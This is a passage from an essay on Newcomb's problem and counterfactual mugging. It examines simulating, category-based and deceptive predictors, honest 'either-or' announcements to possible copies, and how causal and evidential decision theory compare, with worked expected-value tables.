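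In a similar exchange, somebody said that you can predict where a cannonball will land without simulating it. Others answered that you would need its speed, its angle and the weather, and that calculating with these is a simulation. He changed the example to a ball flying east through open air towards a giant tub of jello, where you only have to say whether it will land east or west of where it started. Omega's question about the boxes also has only two possible answers. But a question with two answers can still require a lot of calculation. One critic gave the example of the colour of a single pixel in a huge picture of the Mandelbrot set, an intricate fractal. How much of you Omega has to model depends on how complicated your reasons for choosing are.

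A third example was a chess novice playing a grandmaster. You can predict that the novice will lose without modeling a single move, and the less he knows about chess, the more certain you can be. The defender of simulation replied that a rough model like this would eventually fail if it had to be right in an astronomically large number of games. He added that, unlike novices, who nearly all lose to grandmasters, people divide fairly evenly between one-boxing and two-boxing, so a very accurate predictor has to capture most of what separates the two groups. He conceded that if Omega is allowed more mistakes, its model can be much less like the person.

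This concession makes the argument depend on how accurate Omega must be. Neal thinks that predicting with 0.9999 accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the chooser's thoughts and surroundings, because the choice might depend on whether a memory comes to mind or a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. He had already written in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that the only plausible way to predict accurately was to measure the brain and simulate it. This argument is about human beings, and it doesn't show that every perfect prediction involves running the chooser. The program that applies the EDT formulas is a counterexample to that broader claim.

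The defender of simulation also asked how Omega could know that all humans take one box unless it had simulated some of them. Omega could learn this by watching people, but they would have to believe they were facing Newcomb's problem, which raises a new difficulty about honesty.

### A predictor that publishes its error rates

Another commenter supposes that Omega is right about one-boxers with probability *p*₁ and about two-boxers with probability *p*₂, and that everyone knows both numbers. "This information is public, so there are no lies," he writes. He then asks whether this version converges on the original problem as both probabilities approach 1. If it does, he concludes, any lying in the original makes no difference.

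The expected values do converge, as the EDT formulas show with *p*₁ in place of R for one box and *p*₂ in place of R for both:

| Accuracy for both groups | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.9999 | $999,900 | $1,100 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

EDT recommends one box in every row, and CDT recommends both.

It is a mistake to infer from public error rates that Omega tells no lies. Omega could run slightly defective copies, get one forecast in a hundred wrong as a result, and truthfully publish an accuracy of 0.99. Each copy would still hear "I have already made my prediction" before Omega had made it. Whether anybody hears a falsehood depends on how Omega makes its forecasts, which can't be inferred from its published accuracy.

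The argument therefore requires a series of predictors that approach certainty without simulating anyone. Such a series may exist if the choosers are programs that Omega can reason about mathematically. If Neal is right about human beings, the series stops somewhere below 0.9999. He doesn't consider a predictor with R = 1, because he can't see how one is possible in the real world, or how a chooser could be absolutely certain of having met one.

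Still, the decision theories disagree at any accuracy above 0.5005, and with a much less accurate predictor the chooser could truthfully be told that the contents of Box 2 are already settled. Of the three tests for the force of the puzzle, such a predictor would fail only reliability.

### Predicting from categories of people

Neal describes how somebody could build such a predictor today. He is replying to philosophers who think Newcomb's problem could never really arise, such as Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, who calls it "science-fictional". The predictor sorts people into categories and relies on some kinds of people taking one box more often than others. A category might contain people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These attributes don't need to cause the choice. Height, for example,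 might help only because it is a clue to a person's sex.

Neal wants the predictor to have the same accuracy R for both choices. Simply predicting whatever most people in the category do usually makes the predictor more accurate about one choice than the other, but it can equalize the two accuracies by making some of its predictions at random.

In one of his examples, four-fifths of the population belong to a category in which 5 per cent take one box, and the rest belong to a category in which 55 per cent do. The table shows what this means for a thousand people:

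| | Take one box | Take both | Predictor expects one box from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (800 people) | 40 | 760 | 13.9%, chosen at random |
| Group B (200 people) | 110 | 90 | Everyone |

The predictor is right about all 110 one-boxers in Group B and about 5 or 6 of the 40 in Group A, which is 77 per cent of the 150 one-boxers. It is wrong about all 90 two-boxers in Group B but right about roughly 655 of the 760 in Group A, which is 77 per cent of the 850 two-boxers. With these two groups, the predictor can't be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers at any rate above 77.0 per cent. If it had predicted the majority choice in each group, it would have been right about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers.

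With R = 0.77, the EDT formulas give $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking both. The two theories therefore disagree, even though the predictor knows only which group each person is in.

The best possible accuracy is different for other populations. It is 0.707 in an example with three categories, and 0.941 in another example where all the one-boxers belong to a tenth of the population. To reach 0.941, the predictor has to predict that most people in that tenth will take one box, even though 60 per cent of them take both boxes.

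More attributes should improve the forecasts, but twenty yes-or-no attributes produce over a million categories, and counting the choices in each would require hundreds of millions of people. Neal suggests a statistical model that combines attributes only in pairs, which would need 231 numbers instead of about two million.

The predictor also has to withhold some information. If you know that you are in Group B and that the predictor always fills the box for Group B, then, like the philosophy student in the game show, you already know what is in the box, and even EDT recommends taking both. Neal shows that EDT and CDT still disagree if you know all the percentages but not your own category. It is plausible that you wouldn't know your category if it depended on brain volume or gene variants, and an honest predictor can simply not tell you. Your private knowledge is harder to deal with, because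 if you think of an unusual argument for taking both boxes, you might decide that the predictor's record with other people doesn't apply to you. Narrow categories reduce this risk, because a trait that seems unusual to you might be common within your category.

### Deceiving the people who supply the data

The predictor can't make good forecasts until it knows how often people in each category take one box. To learn this, it has to observe people who believe they are facing a predictor with accuracy R, because people often choose differently when the money is real than when they are asked to imagine the problem. But the predictor doesn't have that accuracy at first, because it doesn't yet have the data.

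In Neal's solution, the predictor falsely tells a sample of people that they are in a real Newcomb problem and fakes the evidence, perhaps by bribing others to say that it predicted them correctly. Neal describes the predictor as "resourceful and unscrupulous".

The accuracy that people are told about might affect their choices, so the predictor may need more than one round of fraud. Suppose it tells its first sample that it is right 90 per cent of the time, and finds that their choices would allow an accuracy of only 80 per cent. It can't use these figures, because people who hear "80 per cent" may choose differently from people who hear "90 per cent". It then tells a new sample that it is right 77 per cent of the time. These people choose as in the table above, which would allow the predictor to achieve the accuracy it falsely announced.

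The predictor can then start the real game. It may have to fake some evidence for the first few participants, but it can tell later participants about its genuine record of successful forecasts. Their belief that the accuracy is 0.77 is then correct and based on true evidence.

Nobody has tried this process, and Neal admits that it could fail. People told that the accuracy is 0.7 might choose in a way that allows only 0.65, people told 0.65 might allow only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. He doesn't expect this, because he sees little reason to think that people become harder to predict as the claimed accuracy falls.

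The closest thing to a trial is an experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992), which Neal discusses. They told 40 people that a program developed at MIT had analysed their earlier answers and predicted whether they would take one box or two. They also said that 92 per cent of previous one-boxers had found the prize in the opaque box, compared with 17 per cent of two-boxers. There was no such program. Of the 40 people, 65 per cent took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of one-boxers and 71 per cent of two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so these figures are probably too high. Even so, a few more rounds might have given them an accuracy figure they could truthfully announce.

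A predictor that doesn't simulate a copy still tells falsehoods, but to the people it gathers data from. They are unquestionably real, so Omega can't be excused on the grounds that it was only talking to a computation. But this kind of predictor can stop lying once it has its data, whereas one that runs copies has to mislead a new copy for every forecast.

This leaves room for a different doubt, since you might be one of the people in the sample. But being in the sample doesn't give you the same reason to take one box as being a copy would. A copy's choice determines what goes into the real chooser's box, whereas a sampled person's choice affects only the forecasts for people who play later. If you care only about your own winnings, CDT recommends both boxes whether or not you are in the sample. EDT also gives its usual answer. Let *s* be your probability of being in the sample, where the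 contents of your box have nothing to do with your choice. Taking one box has the higher expected value if

(1 − *s*) × (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000

With R = 0.77, this holds unless you are more than 99.8 per cent sure that you are in the sample.

*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, by Wolfgang Schwarz, describes a way to get data about a single person without simulating them. You swallow a pill that prevents you from forming memories of the next few minutes. An experimenter then tells you that you faced the same boxes yesterday with the same information, and that today's opaque box contains money only if you took just that box yesterday. These statements can be true on the second day, but if you heard them on the first day, they were false, because you had not yet faced the boxes. Your earlier self takes the place of the simulated copy. Schwarz adds that the experimenter could skip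 the first day and use paid actors as evidence, since you only have to believe that somebody has predicted your choice. This would deceive the real chooser instead of an earlier self.

Counterfactual mugging might allow more honest sampling. Omega could toss a coin for each of a thousand people, ask those who get tails for $100, and use their answers to predict which of the others would have paid. It could truthfully tell each person asked, "If your coin had landed heads, I would have paid you if I expected someone like you to pay on tails." Nobody whose coin landed heads would be told that it landed tails. But Omega couldn't add that nothing else depends on the answer, because a refusal might cost a similar person who got heads $10,000. It also couldn't tell the people it asks how accurate its predictions would be.

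### One prediction for everybody

Neal also describes an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor doesn't distinguish between people. It estimates the proportion of a population who would take one box. It puts the million in everyone's opaque box if this is more than half, and leaves those boxes empty if it is less. You don't know which choice is more popular, but you know the size of the majority, R. If R is 0.8, you know that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of people take one box.

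Your own choice is then evidence about what most people do. Suppose you start out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely, and you consider yourself typical. If you take one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority, and hence that your box is full, is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if you take both boxes, the probability that the opaque box is empty is also 0.8. EDT therefore assigns an expected value of $800,000 to taking one box and $201,000 to taking both, as it would for an ordinary predictor with an accuracy of 0.8. CDT recommends taking both boxes, as usual, because your choice can't affect what is in the opaque one.

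To set this up, the predictor again has to deceive a sample of people. It guesses a proportion, tells them the corresponding R, and tries a different guess if their choices don't match it. Once they match, it can tell later participants the truth. Neal shows that some guess will work if behaviour changes smoothly with the announced R and people who hear "0.5" don't split exactly evenly. He also recommends a population that nobody knows much about, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup last week.

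*newcomb university* quotes Ahmed's claim about Newcomb's problem that, as surely as fire will burn, "so too will one-boxing enrich us". In the impersonal version, one-boxers can't claim to be the ones who get rich, because two-boxers do better in every population. If most people one-box, everybody's box is full, and two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 while one-boxers leave with $1,000,000. If most people two-box, two-boxers leave with $1,000 and one-boxers get nothing. Each one-boxer nonetheless has good evidence that he is about to be rich.

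### Neal's case for both boxes, and Ahmed's answer

Neal thinks you should take both boxes in the impersonal version and the version with categories. He starts with a standard example that works like Nozick's case about heredity. Susan enjoys smoking and believes it is correlated with lung cancer only because a lesion causes both. Almost everyone agrees she should smoke.

Defenders of EDT can agree that Susan should smoke, because she can already infer from her craving that she probably has the lesion, so smoking is no further bad news. Neal therefore changes the story so that everyone craves cigarettes equally and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. Susan now has no sign of the lesion before she decides, so EDT seems to recommend that she abstain. Neal thinks she should still smoke, but he grants that this is an intuitive judgment that a defender of EDT might reject.

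He argues that the boxes are a more complicated case of the same kind. In one of his stories, the participants come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and much else. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because it has seen church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. You don't know which of these matter or how they are connected to your choice, but if you knew all the connections, you would take both boxes, whatever they were. He concludes that you should take both boxes without knowing them.

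The thousand people in the table show why this is persuasive. Two-boxers average $1,000 more than one-boxers in each group. In Group B, they get $1,001,000 and one-boxers get $1,000,000. In Group A, they average about $140,000 and one-boxers about $139,000. One-boxers average more in the population as a whole, $770,000 to $231,000, only because most of them are in Group B, where the boxes are full, and taking one box doesn't move anybody into that group.

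Ahmed rejects the step from what you would do if you knew your group to what you should do when you don't. Neal quotes him as saying that you face different problems before and after you find out your group, because your choice is a symptom of what is in the box only before you find out. So he sees nothing wrong with taking one box in ignorance and both boxes once you know. He says that assuming this change doesn't matter would "beg the question against EDT".

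This answer is consistent, but it has the odd consequence that an evidentialist should turn down free information about what is in the box. Suppose somebody offers to tell you your group for free, and accepting the offer is not itself a clue to the answer. Once you knew your group, you would take both boxes, so before hearing the answer you could expect about $312,000. If you stay ignorant and take one box, EDT puts your expected winnings at $770,000. Ahmed can accept this, since in his view learning your group replaces a good problem with a worse one. But many people will find it hard to believe that learning your group could lower your expected winnings so much when it doesn't change what is in the box.

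Ahmed's positive argument for taking one box is that it has the better average return and everyone can see this in advance. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, objects that this argument would also count against EDT in other cases. He borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox nine times in ten. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you choose a team, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. If you are going to win, you win more by betting on the Red Sox, and if you are going to lose, you lose less, so EDT recommends the Red Sox either way. CDT recommends the Yankees. Over many games, people who follow CDT gain an average of 70 cents per bet, and those who follow EDT lose 70 cents.

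Ahmed replies that an outcome is foreseeable only relative to what the chooser knows. A bettor who knows he will win his bet can foresee a larger win from betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz thinks this builds EDT into the meaning of "foreseeable". His own view is that we should compare only people who face the same facts outside their control, and he admits that he has no neutral justification for it either.

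Ahmed and Schwarz would compare Neal's thousand people differently. Ahmed would compare people who have the same information. Since none of the thousand knows their group, he would compare them all together, and the one-boxers come out ahead. Schwarz would compare people whose boxes have the same contents, and then the two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead. Appealing to dominance doesn't settle the matter because the two sides also disagree about how to formulate that principle, according to a review of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. This disagreement arises even though the participants have heard nothing false.

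## Honest wordings that tell the hearer it may be a copy

A predictor that runs copies can also avoid saying anything false by admitting that it runs them. One LessWrong commenter suggests having Omega announce that either it is simulating you to see how you respond, or this is reality and it has predicted you. He thinks the problem would be "essentially the same", but other commenters disagree. Who is right depends mostly on whether the copy cares how much money the real chooser gets, which the original puzzles never specify.

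### Two announcements that are true for every hearer

In Newcomb's problem, Omega could say: "Either you are a copy I am running to find out what you will choose, or you are the real person and I have already made my prediction. I put a million dollars in the real Box 2 if and only if the copy takes one box." The "either-or" sentence is true whoever hears it, because its first half is true of the copy and its second half is true of the real chooser.

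A matching announcement for counterfactual mugging would be: "I tossed a fair coin. Either it came up tails and you are the real person, or it came up heads and you are a copy I am running to find out what the real person would have done on tails. I am asking you for $100. On heads, I pay the real person $10,000 if the copy hands over the money." The either/or sentence is again true for both hearers, because its first half is true when the real person hears it and its second half is true when the copy does.

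The words that caused trouble, "already" and "tails", now appear only in the half about the real person. Omega can fix its other false statements in the same way. "Nothing you do now can change what is in Box 2" becomes "If you are real, nothing you do now can change what is in Box 2", which correctly describes how Omega runs the game, whether the hearer is real or a copy. The copy can be as faithful as before because it hears the same words as the real chooser.

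Saying "either A or B" could still mislead the hearer, because people usually say it when they don't know which is true, and Omega does know. Someone who has just watched his wife drive off misleads you if he says that "either my wife or my son" took the car. Omega can avoid this by adding, "I know which you are, but I can't tell you without spoiling the forecast." That statement is also true whether the hearer is the person or a copy.

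A careful chooser who knew how Omega makes its forecasts would already wonder whether they were a copy, so the honest wording mainly affects people who would otherwise have believed Omega.

Let *q* be the credence you should have that you are the copy. Neal sets *q* at 1/2 in Newcomb's problem because one copy and one real person hear the announcement, and neither has any evidence about which it is. The same figure is easier to justify in the mugging. Exactly one hearer exists however the coin lands, so *q* equals the chance of heads.

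### Caring about the real chooser

Suppose you want the real chooser to get as much money as possible, even if you are the copy. The table, adapted from Neal, shows what the real chooser receives.

| | You are real, copy took one box | You are real, copy took both | You are the copy, real chooser takes one box | You are the copy, real chooser takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
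| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If you are real, taking both boxes gains $1,000 whatever the copy did. If you are the copy, "taking" one box gains the real chooser $1,000,000 whatever he does later. Neither act dominates the other, so a follower of CDT has to weigh the two possibilities:

gain from taking one box = *q* × 1,000,000 − (1 − *q*) × 1,000

This is positive when *q* is greater than 1/1001. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of being real should therefore take one box, for an expected gain of $1. At *q* = 1/2, the gain is $499,500.

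EDT also recommends one box. Neal puts the EDT estimate of the gain at 999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy, so for a nearly perfect predictor it is about twice the CDT figure. The estimates differ because under EDT you also count the good news that your taking one box gives you about the other hearer's choice, while under CDT you count only what you bring about yourself. If R were 0.5, your choice would be no evidence about the other hearer's, and both rules would give $499,500. The CDT figure still accounts for all the money, because there are two hearers, and if each brings about a gain of $499,500, the real chooser is $999,000 better off in total.

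The same calculation for the mugging is

gain from paying = *q* × 10,000 − (1 − *q*) × 100

You should pay if *q* is greater than 1/101. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of being real should therefore pay, again for an expected gain of $1. At *q* = 1/2, the expected gain from paying is $4,950, the same as the policy of paying was worth before the coin toss.

The match is exact because the two possible hearers correspond to the two ways the coin can land, so averaging over who you might be is the same as averaging over heads and tails. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the copy and the real chooser both exist, so each gets credit for only half of the ex ante gain. EDT also has no extra gain to count in the mugging, because there is no second hearer for your choice to be evidence about. CDT, EDT and the updateless agent all favor paying, and CDT and EDT assign it exactly the same value.

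### Where the argument came from

The idea that you might be the predictor's copy is older than the either-or wording. In the 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson presented it as a way to take one box without believing that the future affects the past. He imagines a chooser who remembers a summer camp counsellor telling him off for hiding candy bars. The chooser counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and decides that an odd number means one box. Any memory might affect the decision like this, so a predictor who reliably gets it right could predict anything else about you. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", on the model of terms from the theory of computation, and concludes that the predictor must be running a copy of you. You can't prove that you are the original by pinching yourself, because the copy pinches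 itself too.

A reader of Aaronson's post objected that a simulator could wait for your choice before deciding what the simulated boxes contain, so you would have no reason to believe that the contents were fixed. Aaronson replied that even if you are simulated, your goal "by assumption" is to maximise the earnings of the real you, whose boxes obey ordinary physics. The argument fails without that assumption, which his post hadn't mentioned.

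*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) contains Neal's first published version of the argument. He says he wrote a paper on it twenty years earlier, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected, and he credits Aaronson and a blogger called "Count Iblis" with reaching it independently. He suggests that a copy might take one box because it sympathizes with the real person, or because it had planned all along to give the money to charity. The charity version is more robust because it doesn't depend on how you feel about your duplicates. If you want a famine relief fund to have a million dollars, you want this just as much if somebody else hands over the cheque.

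Neal also uses the argument to answer Nozick's point that a friend who could see into Box 2 would advise you to take both boxes. He says that if you are in a simulation, your friend may not really be there, and if he is there and understands the situation, he will tell you to take one box. This is right about a friend whom Omega might also have simulated, but a friend who somehow knew he was standing beside the real box would still recommend taking both.

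Aaronson and Neal both have to infer that the predictor runs a copy, either from the difficulty of the task or from the predictor's accuracy. With the either-or wording, Omega tells you this, so you can grant that other methods of prediction exist and still doubt that you are the original. The doubt does require believing that a copy could be in your position. Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a sufficiently detailed simulation of you is itself conscious. Someone who thinks that simulations feel nothing will reason, "I am conscious, so I am the real one," and set *q* to zero. For him, the honest announcement makes Newcomb's problem no easier, because CDT still recommends both boxes and EDT still recommends one. His copy will output the same reasoning, and if it concludes that he should take both boxes, he will find Box 2 empty.

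A mathematics student rediscovered the argument in *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post that applies it to both puzzles. The student assumes a 50 per cent credence in being the copy and treats both possibilities for the other version's choice, or for the contents of the box, as equally likely. One box is then worth $750,250 and both boxes $250,750, a difference of the familiar $499,500. The student's version of the mugging has a prize of $1,000,000 instead of $10,000, so paying gains $499,950. The student admits that the theory may fail at the assumption about caring, but adds that someone designing an agent to maximise utility would want to build this behaviour in.

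A commenter replied that a theory on which your choice affects an earlier prediction can't be CDT. The student answered that the copy chooses before Omega makes its prediction, so every influence runs forward in time, and that the only oddity is that neither chooser knows whether it comes before or after the prediction. Neal added that milder ignorance of this kind is common. For example, you might know from family stories that you are descended from somebody famous, but not whether you are their grandchild or great-grandchild, and CDT can handle that.

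I think an even closer everyday case would be a letter of recommendation.

Suppose that writing a recommendation letter for your student takes an hour, and you don't know whether the hiring committee has already met. If it has, the hour is wasted, but otherwise the letter might get your student the job. You write it if the chance that it arrives in time is high enough, and nobody sees a paradox in this. Cooper and colleagues ask how far the same reasoning extends to other problems involving predictors.

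### A hearer who cares only about its own money

Neal thinks it would be "bizarre" for a copy not to care about the real chooser, since their thoughts are nearly identical and the copy is never sure that it isn't the real chooser. He even doubts that such indifference is coherent. He argues that who you are changes from minute to minute, so if you cared only about yourself and not about people who closely resemble you, you would have no reason to care about your future self.

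This argument is too quick. Your future self resembles you, but it also develops out of you, and many people think this continuity is what matters to self-interest. One LessWrong commenter says he wouldn't want to be thrown into the sun and then simulated down to the last atom, because continuity is important to his sense of self. Uncertainty about who you are also doesn't give you a reason to care about somebody else. A man who knows that either he or his brother has won the lottery can still hope that he is the winner.

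Suppose you care only about what you yourself receive, and Omega ends the simulation without paying the copy. If you are the copy, your choice has no effect on your own payoff, so you can choose as if you were real. CDT recommends taking both boxes, for an expected gain of (1 − *q*) × 1,000. EDT recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, because if you are real, taking one box is evidence that your copy did the same. Neal agrees that a hearer like this faces the usual conflict between CDT and EDT. A higher *q* makes the choice matter less under either rule, but it doesn't change what either rule recommends.

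In the mugging, a selfish hearer who follows CDT or EDT won't pay. If they are real, the coin came up tails and paying costs them $100. If they are the copy, the $10,000 goes to somebody they don't care about. Paying also isn't evidence of a better outcome for them. An updateless agent still pays, so the theories give the same answers under the honest wording as in the original puzzle.

The hearer has to be extremely selfish for this to work. Suppose that *q* is 1/2 and that, if you are the copy, you value a dollar for the real chooser at some fraction *w* of a dollar for yourself. CDT then recommends one box when

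*w* × 1,000,000 > 1,000

so it is enough to value his dollar at more than a tenth of a cent. In the mugging, you should pay if you value it at more than one cent. Many people would give a stranger better terms than that.

### What the copy finds in the box

A reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asks what the simulated you will find when it opens the box. Another reader asks why the predictor wouldn't terminate the simulation, since it already knows what it needs. The first question matters if the copy values simulated money, because the answer can change what a selfish hearer should do.

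Suppose Omega decides whether to fill the simulated Box 2 before the copy chooses, without predicting that choice, and lets the copy spend what it takes. Taking both boxes then gains you $1,000 whether or not you are the copy, so CDT recommends both. Omega can truthfully tell every hearer, "Nothing you do now can change what is in the box in front of you." With a very accurate predictor, EDT still recommends one box unless you are almost certain to be the copy, as it does for someone who might be in the sample a predictor learns from.

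One LessWrong commenter argues that Omega would need several copies of him because he might choose at random, so he is probably a copy and should take both boxes. The commenter is right that CDT recommends both boxes if simulated money counts as much as real money. This holds for any number of copies, because taking both gains $1,000 whether you are a copy or the real chooser. The number does matter under EDT. If Omega runs a thousand copies and you think you are equally likely to be any of them or the real chooser, your chance of being real is only 1/1001, and even EDT recommends both boxes.

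Omega could instead wait until the copy has chosen, then put a simulated million in the simulated box if the copy took only that one. This removes the puzzle, because a selfish copy now earns $999,000 more by taking one box. A selfish agent following CDT should do so if *q* is greater than 1/1000. In the mugging, if Omega takes the copy's simulated $100 and gives it nothing, a selfish agent loses $100 by paying, whether or not it is the copy. If Omega rewards a copy that pays with a simulated $10,000, a selfish agent following CDT should pay if *q* is greater than 1/100. Omega can therefore give a selfish copy much the same incentives as a caring one by rewarding it in the simulation.

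### A copy that is afraid of being switched off

Another commenter objects that the either-or announcement would give you a more urgent concern than money. He argues that you would have to assume at least a 50 per cent chance of being a simulation that Omega will switch off once you answer, so you would try to keep Omega from getting the information it wants. He concludes that this is an interesting problem but different from the original.

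If the simulation ends after either answer, the fear of being switched off gives you a reason not to answer, but no reason to prefer either one box or two. The real chooser has heard the same announcement and has the same fear, so he stalls too. Omega gets no forecast because the copy never answers.

A third commenter says he would take both boxes because taking one might reveal that he knows he is in a simulation, and Omega might then switch him off. Someone replies that there is no reason to expect either choice to affect whether Omega does so. The commenter admits that Omega might also suspect a person who takes both boxes of pretending to be unaware, and that this second-guessing has no end. With the honest wording, his worry has no basis, because Omega has just told the copy that it might be a copy and would have little reason to punish it for knowing that.

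Omega can deal with the stalling by ending the simulation at a set time, regardless of the answer. It could say, "If you are a copy, your simulation will end in an hour whatever you do, and if you haven't answered by then, I will assume you want both boxes." This is still true for every hearer. The copy may be just as frightened, but it can't gain time by refusing to answer, so the fear no longer affects its choice. A kinder Omega could promise to keep the simulation running.

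### The same problem or an ordinary bet

The table applies the three tests for the force of the puzzle to these versions, with *q* at 1/2 and an accurate predictor.

| Version | Do the theories disagree? | Does the hearer know the discouraging fact? | Is the prediction as reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, caring copy | No, all recommend one box | Only "if I am real" | Yes |
| Boxes, selfish copy that gets nothing | Yes | Only "if I am real", but it has nothing at stake otherwise | Yes |
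| Boxes, selfish copy, simulated box filled beforehand | Yes | Yes, about the box in front of it | Yes |
| Boxes, selfish copy, simulated box filled afterwards | No, all recommend one box | Only "if I am real" | Yes |
| Mugging, caring copy | No, all recommend paying | Only "if I am real" | Yes |
| Mugging, selfish copy that gets nothing | Yes, only the updateless agent pays | Only "if I am real", but it has nothing to gain otherwise | Yes |
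| Either puzzle, copy that can delay its end by stalling | Unclear | Only "if I am real" | No, the copy may never answer |

The commenter who called the honest version essentially the same as the original was thinking about which choice is right. If you care only about real money, taking one box is still better, and Omega still pays the same people the same amounts. But Newcomb's problem became famous because two plausible rules, EDT and CDT, give opposite answers to it. In the honest version, they agree for a hearer who cares about the real chooser. Neal says this version is "not directly helpful in judging" between them. He also allows that it might not count as a Newcomb problem at all, since the participants are supposed to be sure of their situation and a possible copy isn't.

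Neal nonetheless concludes that, in the original debate, the appeal of taking one box is no evidence for EDT. Taking one box seems most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong, and he thinks that only a predictor running conscious copies could be that accurate. In that case CDT recommends one box too. This would show that people who favour one box against a nearly perfect predictor are right and that causal reasoning can explain why, but not that they favour it for that reason. It seems unlikely that many of the one-boxers who wrote to *Scientific American* were worried about being simulations, and a defender of EDT can say that they were responding to the predictor's record, as they appeared to be.

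The honest wording changes the mugging even more. In the original, you know you have lost, and Omega asks you to pay anyway for the sake of a prize you can no longer win. A caring hearer of the either-or announcement considers heads and tails equally likely, so paying means risking $100 for an even chance of a $10,000 prize. Omega could have offered this ordinary bet openly before the toss.

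## Does doubt about being a copy work for every kind of predictor?

The either-or wording makes CDT and EDT agree when Omega runs one accurate copy and you care what the real chooser gets. But Omega might make mistakes, run several copies or run none. To see how far the reasoning extends, Cooper and colleagues study problems in which some other part of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, tends to act as you do. They ask whether you can always find reasonable *self-locating beliefs*, meaning beliefs about who or where you are, under which CDT allows the ex ante best policy. They treat your policy as evidence about the predictor, so in Newcomb's problem the best policy is to take one box however the predictor works. In their examples, a copy wants the original to do well.

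### A predictor that is right three times in four

If the predictor is right with probability 0.75, someone who takes one box can expect $750,000 and someone who takes both can expect $251,000, so taking one box is worth $499,000 more ex ante.

Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads, it runs no copy and fills Box 2 or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it runs a copy and fills Box 2 if the copy takes one box. It is right half the time on heads and every time on tails, so it is right 75 per cent of the time overall.

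With one hearer on heads and two on tails, this case has the same structure as *Sleeping Beauty*, a puzzle that the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking before the second. The puzzle is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

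*Halfers* answer 1/2, because Beauty already knew that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the wakings would follow heads. Both split their credence in tails evenly between the two wakings. A halfer facing the predictor therefore has a credence of 1/4 in being the copy, and a thirder has 1/3.

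For a thirder who follows CDT, the gain from taking one box is

1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 ≈ $332,667

This is the gain per hearer. The expected number of hearers is 1.5, and multiplying the unrounded figure by 1.5 gives the ex ante gain of $499,000. Multiplying the halfer's figure of $249,250 by 1.5 gives only $373,875.

Thirders get the right sum because they weight each situation by the expected number of hearers in it, and the ex ante gain is the total of what all those hearers bring about. Halfers give the single hearer on heads as much weight as the two hearers on tails combined, which gives the copy too little weight.

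A predictor could also be right 75 per cent of the time if its simulation were excellent but a careless assistant filled the boxes wrongly one time in four. Neal mentions this kind of mistake. In this case a copy always exists, so halfers and thirders agree on a credence of 1/2 that you are the copy. If you are, taking one box raises the chance of a full box from 1/4 to 3/4, which is worth $500,000 to the real chooser.

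| Predictor and hearer | Credence in being the copy | CDT gain per hearer | Expected hearers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy on tails only, thirder | 1/3 | $332,667 | 1.5 | $499,000 |
| Copy on tails only, halfer | 1/4 | $249,250 | 1.5 | $373,875 |
| Copy always, careless assistant | 1/2 | $249,500 | 2 | $499,000 |

Even when two predictors have the same track record, an agent may need a different credence in being a copy for each one, yet still have the same reason under CDT to take one box.

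With a million dollars at stake, the halfer takes one box too. The halfer and the thirder disagree if the predictor still tosses a coin but the prize in Box 2 is only $2,500. Taking one box is still better ex ante, by $250. A thirder expects to gain about $167 by taking one box and does so. A halfer expects to lose $125 by taking one box, and so takes both. With the usual prizes, a thirder who follows CDT takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for EDT, while a halfer does so only above about 0.501.

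This is convenient for thirders, but that is no reason to think they are right. There are independent arguments for and against 1/3. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal calls the case for 1/3 conclusive, partly because of how Beauty should bet. If she bets on tails at every waking, two-thirds of her bets win in the long run. The philosopher David Lewis defended 1/2. A well-known objection to thirding targets its general form, the *self-indication assumption*, on which your own existence is evidence that there are many observers. Suppose one cosmological theory predicts ten trillion intelligent species and an equally plausible rival predicts ten. A "presumptuous philosopher" who accepts the assumption would favour the first theory a trillion to one, and would still favour it after almost any experimental evidence against it.

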